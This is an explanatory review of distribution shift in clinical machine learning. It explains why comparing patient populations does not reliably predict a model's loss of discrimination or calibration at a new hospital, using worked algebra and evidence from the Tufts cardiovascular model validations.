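# Distribution shift and the limits of similarity-based deployment decisions in clinical machine learning

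## Distribution shift and the decision to deploy by similarity

A clinical prediction model uses facts about a patient, such as age, diagnoses and laboratory results, to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will suffer a later event, such as death after surgery. Developers build the model from the records of one group of patients, and hospitals use it on another. The two groups always differ somewhat, and a model that made accurate predictions for the original patients can make poor ones for new patients.

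Eniolade (2026) reports an extreme case in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*. Eniolade built five models to detect chronic kidney disease from the records of 400 patients at a hospital in Vellore, India. Every model had an AUC of 1.00 on the 61 of those patients held back for testing. AUC measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Eniolade then ran the models on a demonstration dataset of 100 patients from a Boston hospital, 97 of whom had the necessary blood test, and the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.58.

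In the Vellore data, 62.5% of patients had the disease, against 23.7% in Boston, and the Boston patients were on average ten years older. The Boston dataset also lacked 7 of the 24 features that the models required, including appetite and several urine findings. Eniolade filled those columns with typical values from the Vellore data, which carried no information about individual Boston patients. Eniolade calls the exercise a stress test, not a proper validation, and with only 23 cases of disease in Boston, the exact scores mean little. The collapse in performance is also odd, because Eniolade used a formula based on blood creatinine to decide who in Boston had kidney disease, and creatinine was one of the features the models did receive. They should have beaten chance easily, so part of the loss probably came from converting one hospital's records into the other's format.

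The loss in performance is usually smaller. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a systematic review of models for intensive care, found that the AUC often fell by about 0.05 to 0.1 on patients from outside the data used to develop the models. Only a third of the studies had tested their models on such patients.

A model's *development population* is the group of patients whose data developers used to build it, and its *deployment population* is the group on whom a hospital uses it or would use it. A *distribution shift* is any systematic difference between the two populations' data. Many hospitals face such a shift. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a US government survey which found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of these, 80% got at least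 some of it from their electronic records supplier, which will usually have developed it on data from other hospitals' patients.

### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians sort distribution shifts by which part of the data changes. In *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) define three kinds, using X for a patient's recorded features and Y for the outcome.

In a *covariate shift*, the mix of features, P(X), changes, while P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome for a patient with given features, stays the same. For example, one hospital sees more 80-year-olds than another, but an 80-year-old with a given blood pressure and history runs the same risk in both. This shift can harm a model because development data are finite. The model's estimates are less reliable for kinds of patient that were rare in those data, so its errors grow at a new hospital where such patients are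 common. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* that with unlimited data, and some overlap between the populations, a developer would recover the correct P(Y | X) and the shift would do no harm.

A *prevalence shift* is a change in how common the outcome is, P(Y). In the strict version, which Guan and colleagues call label shift, only the proportions change. Patients with the disease look the same as before, and so do patients without it. Suppose that 20% of patients have sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in the development hospital, and 10% in the hospital that adopts the model. The odds of sepsis are 1 to 4 in the first hospital and 1 to 9 in the second, so Bayes' rule divides every patient's odds by 2.25. A patient to whom the model assigns a 30% risk actually has a risk of about 16%.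 The model overstates the risk for every patient, and would understate it if sepsis were more common in the second hospital than in the first.

In *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets*, a model for dengue, a viral fever, kept a fairly good AUC on new datasets, but its predicted risks were consistently too high or too low because the disease was more common in some datasets than in others. A simple adjustment could often correct the predictions, but it required knowing the local prevalence, and attempts to estimate prevalence without local outcomes failed.

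An *outcome-relation shift*, often called concept shift, is a change in P(Y | X), so that the same recorded features imply a different risk. New laboratory tests can cause it. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, in the *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*. Older troponin tests were positive almost exclusively in heart attacks. Newer, more sensitive tests are positive in a variety of conditions, so a detectable level is now weaker evidence of a heart attack.

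Changing a diagnostic definition has a similar effect, because it changes what counts as Y. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran one sepsis model on 198,494 hospital visits and scored the same predictions against three established definitions of sepsis. The share of visits with sepsis was 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.9% under the three definitions, and the AUC was 0.94, 0.85 and 0.89, respectively.

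In practice, shifts rarely occur alone. As a population ages, disease usually becomes more common, so a covariate shift tends to change the prevalence too. In the sepsis arithmetic above, the risk for a given set of features also changed, but only because the baseline did. The term "outcome-relation shift" is most useful for changes that go beyond the baseline, where a feature or a diagnosis has come to mean something else. Clinical statisticians often use different words for much the same division. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, for example, uses the terms case-mix shift, event rate shift and predictor–outcome association shift.

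### Discrimination, calibration and case mix

*External validation* is the direct way to find out whether a model still performs well after a shift. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, define it as measuring a model's performance on a different but relevant dataset that was not used to develop the model. Researchers apply the unchanged model to the new patients and compare its predictions with the patients' actual outcomes. When the new patients come from the site where the model would be used, this is called *local validation*.

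Performance has two main aspects. *Discrimination* is how well the model separates patients who have the outcome from those who do not. The AUC measures this as the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient without it. *Calibration* is how closely the predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model assigns a group of patients an average risk of 40%, about 40% of them should have the outcome.

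Discrimination and calibration can each fail without the other. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, performed over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Its AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so it could still rank patients by risk. But it increasingly overestimated that risk. At the start of the period it predicted an average mortality of 5.6% when 4.1% of patients died, and by the end it predicted 7.6% when 2.8% died. Such errors matter a great deal when a decision depends on a risk threshold. If doctors offer a biopsy to every man whose predicted risk of serious prostate cancer is at least 10%, a model that overstates the risk will lead many men to have biopsies they do not need.

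A pure prevalence shift worsens calibration but leaves the AUC unchanged, because it multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor and so preserves their order. The lower rate of kidney disease in Boston can therefore explain why Eniolade's models gave risks that were far too high, but it cannot by itself explain why they lost the ability to rank patients.

Discrimination also depends on *case mix*, the spread of patient characteristics and risks in a population. According to *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, case mix can change a model's performance even when every feature affects risk in the same way everywhere. Van Calster and colleagues explain that when patients are similar, their predicted risks are similar too, so it is harder to distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. A fall in AUC at a new hospital may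 therefore mean that the model's risk estimates are wrong, or only that the hospital's patients are more alike.

### Why hospitals compare populations

External validation needs outcomes, which can be slow to arrive. A model that predicts five-year survival, for example, takes five years to check on new patients. In the meantime, the hospital has its patients' characteristics and the model's predictions but does not know whether the predictions were right. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) call this the "evaluation gap" in *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences*.

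Some outcomes are never recorded for part of the population. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) examines intensive care records that include an outcome only for patients whose clinicians ordered the relevant laboratory test. Clinicians presumably order tests for the patients they are worried about, so the patients with known outcomes are a poor guide to the rest.

Sample size is a further obstacle. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the rarer outcome group. In the Swedish heart attack registry that Elayan and colleagues used, 351 of 166,394 patients had a cardiac arrest outside hospital within 90 days of discharge. At that rate, a study would need about 47,000 patients to include 100 cardiac arrests, more than most single hospitals could gather in a reasonable time. Riley and colleagues add that collecting good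 new data for validation can be slow and expensive, while existing records are often cheaper but have limited value if their quality is low.

Patient features, by contrast, are already in the hospital's database when a vendor offers it a tool. The hospital can compare them with the features of the development population, and it is reasonable to expect the comparison to be informative. Riley and colleagues note that the more a validation dataset differs from the development data, the greater the potential for miscalibration. In *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and CHAI, a coalition on health AI, advise hospitals to find out whether a tool's training data were suitably representative. They warn that a tool developed mainly on younger, healthy patients may do worse on older ones.

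The same guidance calls for testing on the specific populations a tool serves, and many hospitals evaluate their models. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated the accuracy of at least some of their models, and 71% had done so for all or most, so more than a quarter did not report evaluating most of their models. Hospitals are most tempted to rely on comparing populations where local testing is hardest, and there the comparison may be the only basis for the decision to deploy.

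### The similarity check and its four possible results

A *similarity check* is any comparison of this kind that someone uses to decide whether to use a model. It takes three forms.

Experts can grade how closely the two populations match by reading descriptions of who was eligible, the type of hospital, how ill the patients were, and how staff took the measurements. This needs no access to individual records, and a knowledgeable reader may notice something that the data do not show, such as a new troponin test. But the grade depends on who is judging and on how much the developers wrote down.

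Alternatively, an analyst can compare the two datasets with a statistic. In Guan and colleagues' formulation, the analyst measures the discrepancy between the two sets of features and declares a shift if it exceeds a threshold fixed in advance. Elayan and colleagues use a related method, a "membership model", which estimates from a patient's features which of two datasets the patient came from. They built theirs to reweight development data, but such a model can also be used to compare datasets. If it does no better than guessing, the datasets are alike on those features.

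The remaining form scores each patient. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) does this with a generative model, which learns the patterns of the development data, to measure how well each new patient fits them. A patient whose data look unlike the development data by such a measure is an *out-of-distribution patient*. A hospital could in principle use the clinical model for most of its patients and withhold it from those who are out-of-distribution.

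Whatever its form, the check either passes or warns, and the model then either holds up or does not.

| | Model performs as well as before | Model performs badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Populations look similar (check passes)** | Correct approval | Missed failure |
| **Populations look dissimilar (check warns)** | False alarm | Correct warning |

A *missed failure* puts patients at risk because clinicians act on wrong predictions with apparent assurance that the model suits their hospital. An outcome-relation shift is the obvious cause. Choi and colleagues observe that checking whether the outcome depends on the features in the same way in both populations requires outcomes from the new one. The sepsis comparison by Dutta and colleagues shows how a check on features can miss such a shift. The features were the same under all three definitions, so the check would have found perfect similarity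 each time, even though the AUC varied by 0.09.

A *false alarm* leads a hospital to reject a useful model or pay for a study to show that it works. Differences that don't affect the prediction can cause one. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* notes that individual patients may be unusual on features that hardly affect the model's output. Differences between whole hospitals can also cause false alarms. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* compared three intensive care datasets. Between any two of them, 37% to 60% of the 48 features examined differed with high statistical significance, so a check that warned at every such difference would warn about every pair.

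The cell of the table a case belongs in also depends on how performance is measured. In 2011, EuroSCORE's AUC had held up but its calibration had failed. A check that passed it would count as a correct approval if performance is measured by AUC, but as a missed failure if it is measured by calibration.

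## Why a difference between populations does not measure a model's error

The difference between a hospital's patients and the development population is a separate quantity from the model's error rate on those patients. Simple algebra shows how the two are related.

### Splitting the change in error

Each patient has a type x, defined by their recorded features. In the development population, type x makes up a share p(x) of patients, and the model is wrong about a fraction r_P(x) of them. In the deployment population, the share is q(x) and the error rate is r_Q(x). The model's average error is the sum, over all types, of each type's share times its error rate, which is Σ p(x) r_P(x) in development and Σ q(x) r_Q(x) in deployment.

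Now imagine an intermediate hospital with the new mix of patients and the old error rates. Its average error would be Σ q(x) r_P(x). Going from development to deployment by way of this hospital splits the change into two steps:

Change in average error = Σ [q(x) − p(x)] r_P(x) + Σ q(x) [r_Q(x) − r_P(x)]

The first sum is the effect of the new mix. It is positive when the types that the model handles badly become more common. The second sum is the effect of new error rates within types. If x includes every feature the model uses, all patients of one type get the same prediction, so the error rate for that type can change only if the outcome's dependence on the features changes. Under a pure covariate shift, the second sum is zero. (With broader types, such as age groups, a change of mix inside a group can also alter its error rate.)

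Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) use the same split in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*. The split works for any measure that averages a score over patients, such as the share of wrong predictions. The AUC compares pairs of patients, so it needs a different method to separate case mix from faults in the model.

The developer can work out only p and q in the formula from the features of the two populations. The development data include outcomes, so the developer can also work out r_P, but r_Q requires outcomes from the new hospital.

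With p, q and r_P, a hospital can put a limit on the first sum. The *total variation distance* between the two mixes is half the sum of the absolute differences between p(x) and q(x). It equals the share of patients who would have to change type to turn one mix into the other. In the worst case, all of them would move from the type with the lowest error rate to the type with the highest, so the first sum can be no larger, in either direction, than

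total variation distance × (highest r_P − lowest r_P).

No such limit exists for the second sum. Whatever the features look like, r_Q could be anything from 0% to 100%.

### Two models and three hospitals

Suppose 80% of the development population are younger patients and 20% are older. Model 1 is wrong about 10% of patients in both groups. Model 2 is wrong about 5% of the younger patients and 30% of the older ones. Both have an average error of 10%, so they would look equally good if a vendor reported only that figure.

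Hospital A has the reverse mix, with 20% younger patients and 80% older. Hospital B has the same mix as the development population, but it has adopted a new laboratory test to decide who has the disease, and this raises model 1's error in younger patients to 25%.

| Model and setting | Younger / older patients | Distance from development | Error in younger / older | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
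| Model 1, development | 80% / 20% | – | 10% / 10% | 10% |
| Model 2, development | 80% / 20% | – | 5% / 30% | 10% |
| Model 1, hospital A | 20% / 80% | 0.6 | 10% / 10% | 10% |
| Model 2, hospital A | 20% / 80% | 0.6 | 5% / 30% | 25% |
| Model 1, hospital B | 80% / 20% | 0 | 25% / 10% | 22% |

At hospital A, a similarity check would warn about both models, but the warning about model 1 would be a false alarm. Model 1's error rate is the same for every age group, so a change in the age mix can't affect its average error. Model 2's error rates span 25 percentage points, and its average error rises by 0.6 times that, or 15 points. At hospital B, the check would find a distance of zero and pass a model whose error has more than doubled.

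The distance between two populations also doesn't indicate whether a model's error will rise or fall. At a hospital where 95% of patients were younger, the distance would be 0.15 and model 2's average error would fall to 6.25%.

### Statistical significance and size

Many similarity checks use a significance test in place of a distance. Such a test measures how surprising the observed difference would be if the two populations were really the same, and the result depends on the number of patients as well as the size of the difference. Suppose that 20% of patients are older at one hospital and 21% at another, with n patients in each. The usual test statistic, z, is the difference divided by its standard error:

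z = 0.01 / √(2 × 0.205 × 0.795 / n)

Here 0.205 is the share of older patients in the two hospitals combined. With 100,000 patients per hospital, z is about 5.5, far above the conventional threshold of 1.96. With 500 per hospital, it is about 0.4. The total variation distance is 0.01 in both cases, enough to raise model 2's average error by a quarter of a percentage point.

Small samples cause the opposite mistake. If 10 of 50 patients are older at one hospital and 17 of 50 at another, z is only about 1.6 and the check passes. But if those shares hold for all the hospitals' patients, model 2's error would rise from 10% to 13.5%. The share of features that differ significantly, such as the 37% to 60% found between pairs of intensive care datasets, also depends on how many records each dataset holds.

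### Why data without outcomes cannot reveal the second sum

Another hospital could have the same patients as hospital B but still use the old laboratory test. The two hospitals' data would be identical except for the outcomes, so any calculation that doesn't use outcomes would have to give the same result for both. Yet model 1's error would be 22% at one hospital and 10% at the other.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that an analyst cannot estimate a model's accuracy in a deployment population without making some assumption about the shift, even if they know everything about the development population and the exact mix of features in the deployment population. For an arbitrary model, the estimate is possible only if the assumption and the data together determine exactly how the outcome depends on the features in the new population. Therefore,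 no single method works for every kind of shift.

Knowing how common each outcome is doesn't help much in estimating a model's error. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives an artificial example with two features, x₁ and x₂, that have the same bell-shaped distribution. The outcome changes from x₁²x₂ plus noise to x₁x₂² plus noise. Since the features are interchangeable, the overall distribution of outcomes stays the same, and a test on 50,000 samples found no difference in either the features or the outcomes. But for a case with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the expected outcome falls from 4 to 2. Only data that pair each outcome with its features can show this change.

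New equipment, like new laboratory tests and diagnostic definitions, can change the relation between features and outcome while the patients stay the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the monitoring equipment there gives different readings for the same patient. The features might look different too, but an analyst who saw only the features could easily mistake the new readings for a sign of sicker or healthier patients.

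Recording habits can have the same effect. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) considers changes in clinical practice that alter what staff record and when. For example, one hospital might order a blood test only when a doctor is worried, while another orders it for everyone. The presence of a result is then a warning sign only in the first hospital. Such a change alters both the mix of recorded features and their relation to the outcome, even if the patients and their illnesses are the same.

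### When similarity does inform

A feature comparison is a good guide to error if the relation between features and outcome is stable, the compared features affect the model's predictions, and the model's error varies across those features. Stability makes the second sum zero, and the other two conditions allow the first sum to be nonzero.

Standard tests for distribution shift do not measure whether a feature matters. In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, two features shifted between the populations. Three common tests flagged both, although one feature had no influence on the model's predictions or the outcome.

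Even a large shift in features that do matter can be harmless, as Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) illustrate in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. In one of their examples, people with and without the outcome form two well-separated clusters, and the share with the outcome falls from 70% to 30%. A model that divides people halfway between the clusters misclassifies about 2.3% of each group, so its overall error stays at about 2.3% whatever the mix, though its risk estimates would still need adjusting for the lower prevalence. Podkopaev and Ramdas conclude that an alarm should depend on a rise in the model's error, which they test for using outcomes.

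If the outcome relation is stable, a hospital can estimate a model's error by applying the known error rates to its own mix of patients, which is better than measuring a distance. For model 2 at hospital A, this gives 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30% = 25%, the correct answer, before the hospital has recorded any outcomes. *Beyond the Training Distribution* extends the method to models with many features by giving more weight to errors on the kinds of development patient that are more common at the new hospital. It also corrects for patients whose outcomes are missing because nobody ordered the test. In an experiment with real intensive care features and simulated outcomes, the resulting estimate was the least biased of four at all three hospitals whose patients differed from the development hospital's.

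The method requires enough overlap between the populations. It also assumes that the relation between the predictors and the outcome is the same in both, which the available data cannot confirm. In simulations that broke this assumption, all the estimates became more biased as the relation differed more between the populations.

Some evidence suggests that differences in features can help predict the size of the second sum. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) analysed 680 social science studies, which tested 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. Differences in participants' features did not fully explain the differences in results between sites. However, the remaining shift was often smaller than the shift in features, and regular enough that the feature shift helped to predict its size. If the same were true of hospitals, a similarity check would provide some information about outcome-relation shift. But the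 pattern would first have to be established using outcomes from many hospitals, and it would not protect a hospital like B, where the features haven't changed.

Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) report the clinical evidence that looks most favourable to similarity in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*. They studied patients at six hospitals who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. Calibration was worse between hospitals with less similar data, with rank correlations of 0.61 for patients treated by surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. But their measure of similarity included the outcome as well as the features. When they compared hospitals on average outcomes alone, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.74, so the outcomes may account for much of the pattern. A hospital without outcome data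 could not calculate either measure.

### Where real losses come from

Researchers who have outcomes from both populations can calculate how much each part contributes to a real loss. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents one method. The two-part formula cannot be applied to a type of patient that never appears in the development data, because nobody can measure r_P for it. The method therefore compares error rates only on a "shared" mix, which gives most weight to types that are common in both populations. The loss then has three parts, one for moving from the development mix to the shared mix, one for the change in error rates on the shared mix, and one for moving from the shared mix to the deployment mix. For model 2 at hospital A, the shared mix is half younger and half older, with an average error of 17.5%. The two changes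 of mix contribute 7.5 points each, and the change in error rates contributes nothing.

Cai and colleagues tried this on US census data with a model that predicts whether a person has a job. They trained the model in West Virginia, where its accuracy was 70%, and tested it in Maryland, where its accuracy was 61%. About 6.3 percentage points of the drop came from a difference in how the features relate to employment, and 2.1 came from a difference in the mix of features. They had deliberately left education out of the model. People in Maryland are more educated on average, so residents who looked the same on the remaining features had different chances of employment in the two states. A new model that included education reached 70% in Maryland. When they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on the general population, nearly all of the 17-point drop came from the mix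 of features.

In another experiment, they tried to make two populations look alike to a model that classifies land use from satellite images. They used a training method that favors internal features whose distributions are hard to tell apart in the old and new images. With ordinary training, differences in the model's internal features accounted for the whole drop in performance of about 7.4 points. The new method cut their contribution to 1.7 points, but the part due to changes in how the features relate to the outcome rose from zero to 5.3. The total drop was still about 7 points.

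When both kinds of shift occur, how much of the change in error is attributed to each also depends on which is applied first. Suppose a hospital has hospital A's patients and hospital B's laboratory test. Model 1's average error there is 13%, a rise of 3 points. If the patient mix changes first, it adds nothing and the new test adds all 3 points. If the test changes first, it adds 12 points, and the change of mix then subtracts 9, because fewer patients are in the younger group that the test affects. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) averages over all orders, which here gives 7.5 points to the test and −4.5 to the mix.

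Zhang and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts death in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the US Midwest and tested on hospitals in the South. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted risk and actual outcome. The difference in age accounted for 29.5% of the rise in error, although they had removed some older patients from the Midwestern data to make that difference larger. Adding older patients to the training data reduced the loss in performance by 36.6%. In a second study, on tissue slides from five hospitals, most of the loss in detecting tumours came from differences in the images, and little came from differences in how the images relate to the outcome.

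That contrast between records and images fits the explanation in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023). An image usually contains most of what an expert needs to label it, but a table of recorded features often omits things that affect the outcome, such as a patient's lifestyle or income. If these differ between places, the same recorded features imply different risks. Liu and colleagues examined 169 pairs of populations in which a model lost more than 8 percentage points of accuracy. In 87% of the pairs, changes in the relation between features and outcome accounted for more than half of the loss. An expanded analysis in 2024, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, again found that such changes were the most common kind of shift.

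These results come from census and traffic data, and the 87% applies only to pairs with a large loss. The share was 100% for a taxi-trip model moved from New York to Bogotá, but only 13% for a public health insurance model moved from 2010 to 2017. Clinical models also mostly use tables of recorded features, so the explanation probably applies to them, but the proportion may differ.

Medical studies have found both kinds of shift together. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, tested a model that identifies skin conditions, built from US cases, on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The Colombian patients were older, the photographs differed, and some conditions were more or less common than in the US data among people of the same age and sex. The model's accuracy varied between age groups by about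 1 percentage point in the US data and by almost 13 in the Colombian data. A model with similar error rates across groups in development, as model 1 had, can therefore have uneven error rates at a new site.

Singh and colleagues tested a model that predicts unplanned readmission. When they moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves poorer patients, its accuracy fell by 6.1%. In a subgroup that made up 42% of the new hospital's patients, it fell by 15.4%. They linked the number of emergency department visits to both the change in patient mix and the change in how patients' features related to readmission. The two hospitals' data teams had extracted this number from the records in different ways. Once the researchers corrected the extraction, the change in patient mix no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup. A simple comparison of features might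 have drawn attention to the visit counts, but outcome data would have been needed to show which difference between the hospitals was reducing the model's accuracy.

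## Cardiovascular risk models graded by how alike the patients were

Testing whether similarity predicts performance requires many models, each tried on new patients with known outcomes, and a grade for how closely those patients match the ones used to develop the model. Probably the largest such test comes from Tufts Medical Center in Boston, which keeps a registry of 1,382 models for people who have cardiovascular disease or are at risk of it. *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models* (Wessler, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) compared the results of the published validations of these models with clinicians' grades of similarity. *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models* (Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues, 2022) reports 158 further validations that the team ran on patient records from clinical trials.

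Developers published the models between 1990 and 2015, and nearly all are regressions, which calculate risk from a weighted sum of patient features. The results may not apply to more flexible machine learning models. Researchers have more recently studied the same question in other diseases, but on a much smaller scale.

### How clinicians graded the populations

The Tufts team first planned a single similarity scale for every disease. *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work*, the team's full report to its funder, explains why they dropped it. When they showed their advisers a model tested on a trial of heart attack patients, the discussion turned to differences that a general scale would miss. Prospects are quite different for patients in the middle of a heart attack, those who had one in the past month and those with stable disease long afterwards. The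 team therefore wrote separate criteria for each of ten conditions.

The criteria covered five domains: place of recruitment, eligibility, treatment, study period, and length of follow-up. Two clinicians compared each pair of populations on these points, and the team settled disagreements. The clinicians did not know the model's original AUC or how common the outcome was in either population, so neither figure could influence the grade.

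The team classed new patients as "closely related" to the development population if they came from the same dataset but from a different period or place that the developers had set aside. "Related" populations came from different datasets with no clinically relevant differences, and "distantly related" ones had at least one such difference. The team excluded validations on patients with a different disease or outcome. A hospital that buys a model from a vendor will rarely have patients closely related to the development population, so the most relevant comparison for it is between related and distantly related populations.

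A relevant difference between patient groups can be easy to overlook. One model in the registry predicts outcomes after a heart attack, and its developers built it with data from a trial in which every patient received clot-dissolving drugs. The Tufts team tested it on another trial of heart attack patients, in which fewer than half had received the drugs and some had joined after leaving hospital. The AUC fell by 24%.

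Wessler and colleagues say the grading is laborious and takes substantial clinical expertise. Gulati and colleagues add that it is inherently subjective and difficult to extend to other diseases. A hospital could not simply apply the cardiovascular criteria to a sepsis model.

### Losses in the published validations

An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so Wessler and colleagues measured how much of a model's advantage over chance survived:

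Change in discrimination = (new AUC − development AUC) / (development AUC − 0.5)

A fall from 0.80 to 0.75, for example, is a loss of 0.05 out of 0.30, or 17%. The clinicians graded 1,702 validations, but 648 of them lacked one of the two AUCs, so the changes below are for the remaining 1,054.

| Grade | Validations graded | Median AUC on new patients | Median change in discrimination | Middle half of changes |
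|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closely related | 123 | 0.78 | −3.7% | −13.2% to +3.1% |
| Related | 862 | 0.75 | −9.0% | −27.6% to +3.9% |
| Distantly related | 717 | 0.70 | −17.2% | −42.3% to 0% |

The median loss in performance was larger when the patients were less alike, as supporters of similarity checks would expect. For a model with a development AUC of 0.80, the medians correspond to new AUCs of about 0.79, 0.77 and 0.75. But the ranges overlap a great deal. Performance fell by 13.2% or more in a quarter of the closely related validations, and it held steady or improved in a quarter of the distantly related ones.

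Suppose a hospital treats any loss above 17.2% as a failure, and uses a model only if the hospital's patients are at least "related" to the development population. Half of its rejections would be false alarms, because half of the distantly related validations had a loss below 17.2%. Among related populations, between a quarter and a half of the approvals would be missed failures.

Some of this overlap is probably noise. The median distantly related validation had 681 patients, 52 of whom had the outcome. In a study of that size, an AUC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.04, which is roughly 15% of the original discrimination of a model that started at 0.77. Chance alone could therefore make many stable models look worse and some failing ones look fine, and the true changes must vary less than the measured ones.

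The grade was also more useful for some diseases than for others. For heart valve disease, the median loss was 6.3% in related populations and 31.8% in distantly related ones. For models that predict a first cardiovascular event in the general population, the losses were almost the same, at 15.2% and 16.1%. For chronic heart failure, the loss was larger in related populations (21.3%) than in distantly related ones (17.2%). Distantly related populations had the larger median loss in eight of the ten conditions, though several of these comparisons involve few validations.

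Closely and distantly related validations might also differ in other ways that affect the AUC. For example, developers often publish closely related validations in the same article as the model, and they have a stake in a good result. Wessler and colleagues adjusted for who carried out the validation, the type of data, the modelling method and several other factors. Before adjustment, distantly related populations lost 15.6 percentage points more discrimination than closely related ones. After adjustment, the difference was 9.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 18.8, which is compatible with either a large effect of relatedness or almost none.

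After adjustment, models lost only 1.3 points more in "related" populations than in closely related ones, and the interval included zero. Most of the information seems to have come from the clinicians' judgment that a clinically relevant difference existed. A difference of more than 40% in outcome prevalence had no clear effect, as expected if a change in prevalence alone leaves the AUC unchanged.

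How carefully developers built a model predicted its loss at least as well as relatedness did. *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work* scored 556 models on six criteria, such as whether the developers had enough outcomes for the number of features and whether they corrected for overfitting (fitting chance patterns in the development data). The 20 models that met every criterion had a median loss of 0.9%, compared with 12% for those that failed at least one. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points (interval 6.6 to 28). Twenty models is a small group, but a hospital can check these criteria in the development paper before it has any outcomes of its own.

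### Separating a narrower case mix from a wrong model

Readers cannot tell from published AUCs how much of a drop comes from case mix and how much from errors in the model. To separate the two, Gulati and colleagues obtained individual patient records from 17 clinical trials in acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and closely related emergencies), heart failure, and the prevention of first cardiovascular events. They could run only 104 of the 674 candidate models, mostly because the trials had not recorded the features the other models needed.

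They then calculated a *model-based C-statistic* for each validation. This is the C-statistic (another name for the AUC) that the model would have in the new population if all its predicted risks were correct. It depends only on how widely those predictions are spread.

For example, suppose half of a hospital's patients have a 10% risk and the other half a 40% risk, and a model predicts every patient's risk correctly. The high-risk half will include four-fifths of the patients who have the outcome and two-fifths of those who do not. If we randomly pick one patient with the outcome and one without it, the first has the higher predicted risk 48% of the time, and the two are tied 44% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of 0.70. At a second hospital, the two risks are 20% and 30%. The average risk is still 25% and the model's predictions are still correct, but the AUC is only 0.57.

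If the model's actual AUC at the second hospital were 0.54, then 0.13 of the fall from 0.70 would be due to case mix and 0.03 to errors in the model. This splits the fall in AUC roughly as the two-part formula splits average error. The model-based AUC requires no outcome data, so a hospital could calculate it before using a model. The hospital would learn how well the model could rank its patients at best, but not whether the predictions were correct.

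Among the trials, the median loss of discrimination was 30% in the 57 related pairs and 55% in the 101 distantly related pairs. These losses are much larger than those in the published validations, partly because trials tend to admit a narrow range of patients. Case mix accounted for about two-thirds of the loss in related pairs and about half in distantly related pairs.

*Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work* reports a median model-based C-statistic of 0.69 for related pairs and 0.68 for distantly related pairs. The actual AUCs were 0.67 and 0.62. Relative to the model-based figures, related pairs lost 11% of their discrimination above chance (0.5), and distantly related pairs lost 33%. This is the best evidence from Tufts in favour of similarity grading, because the clinicians' grades tracked faults in the risk estimates and not just the spread of risk.

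But the pattern varied by condition. In acute coronary syndrome, the median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.70, and even a correct model would have reached only 0.71, so nearly all the loss came from case mix. In chronic heart failure, models did no better in related trials than in distantly related ones, although only 5 of the 28 pairs were related.

### Calibration

Relatedness predicted only one of the two calibration measures that Gulati and colleagues used, the *calibration slope*. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means that the model exaggerates the differences between patients, with predictions that are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. The median slope was 0.77 in related pairs and 0.59 in distantly related pairs. If a logistic regression assigns two patients risks of 40% and 10%, the first patient's predicted odds are six times the second's. The true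 ratio would be about 4 with a slope of 0.77 and about 2.9 with a slope of 0.59.

The second measure was the average gap between predicted and observed risk, divided by the share of patients who had the outcome. It was 0.53 in pairs that clinicians graded as related and 0.52 in pairs they graded as distantly related. In a population where 10% of patients have the outcome, either value means a typical error of about five percentage points.

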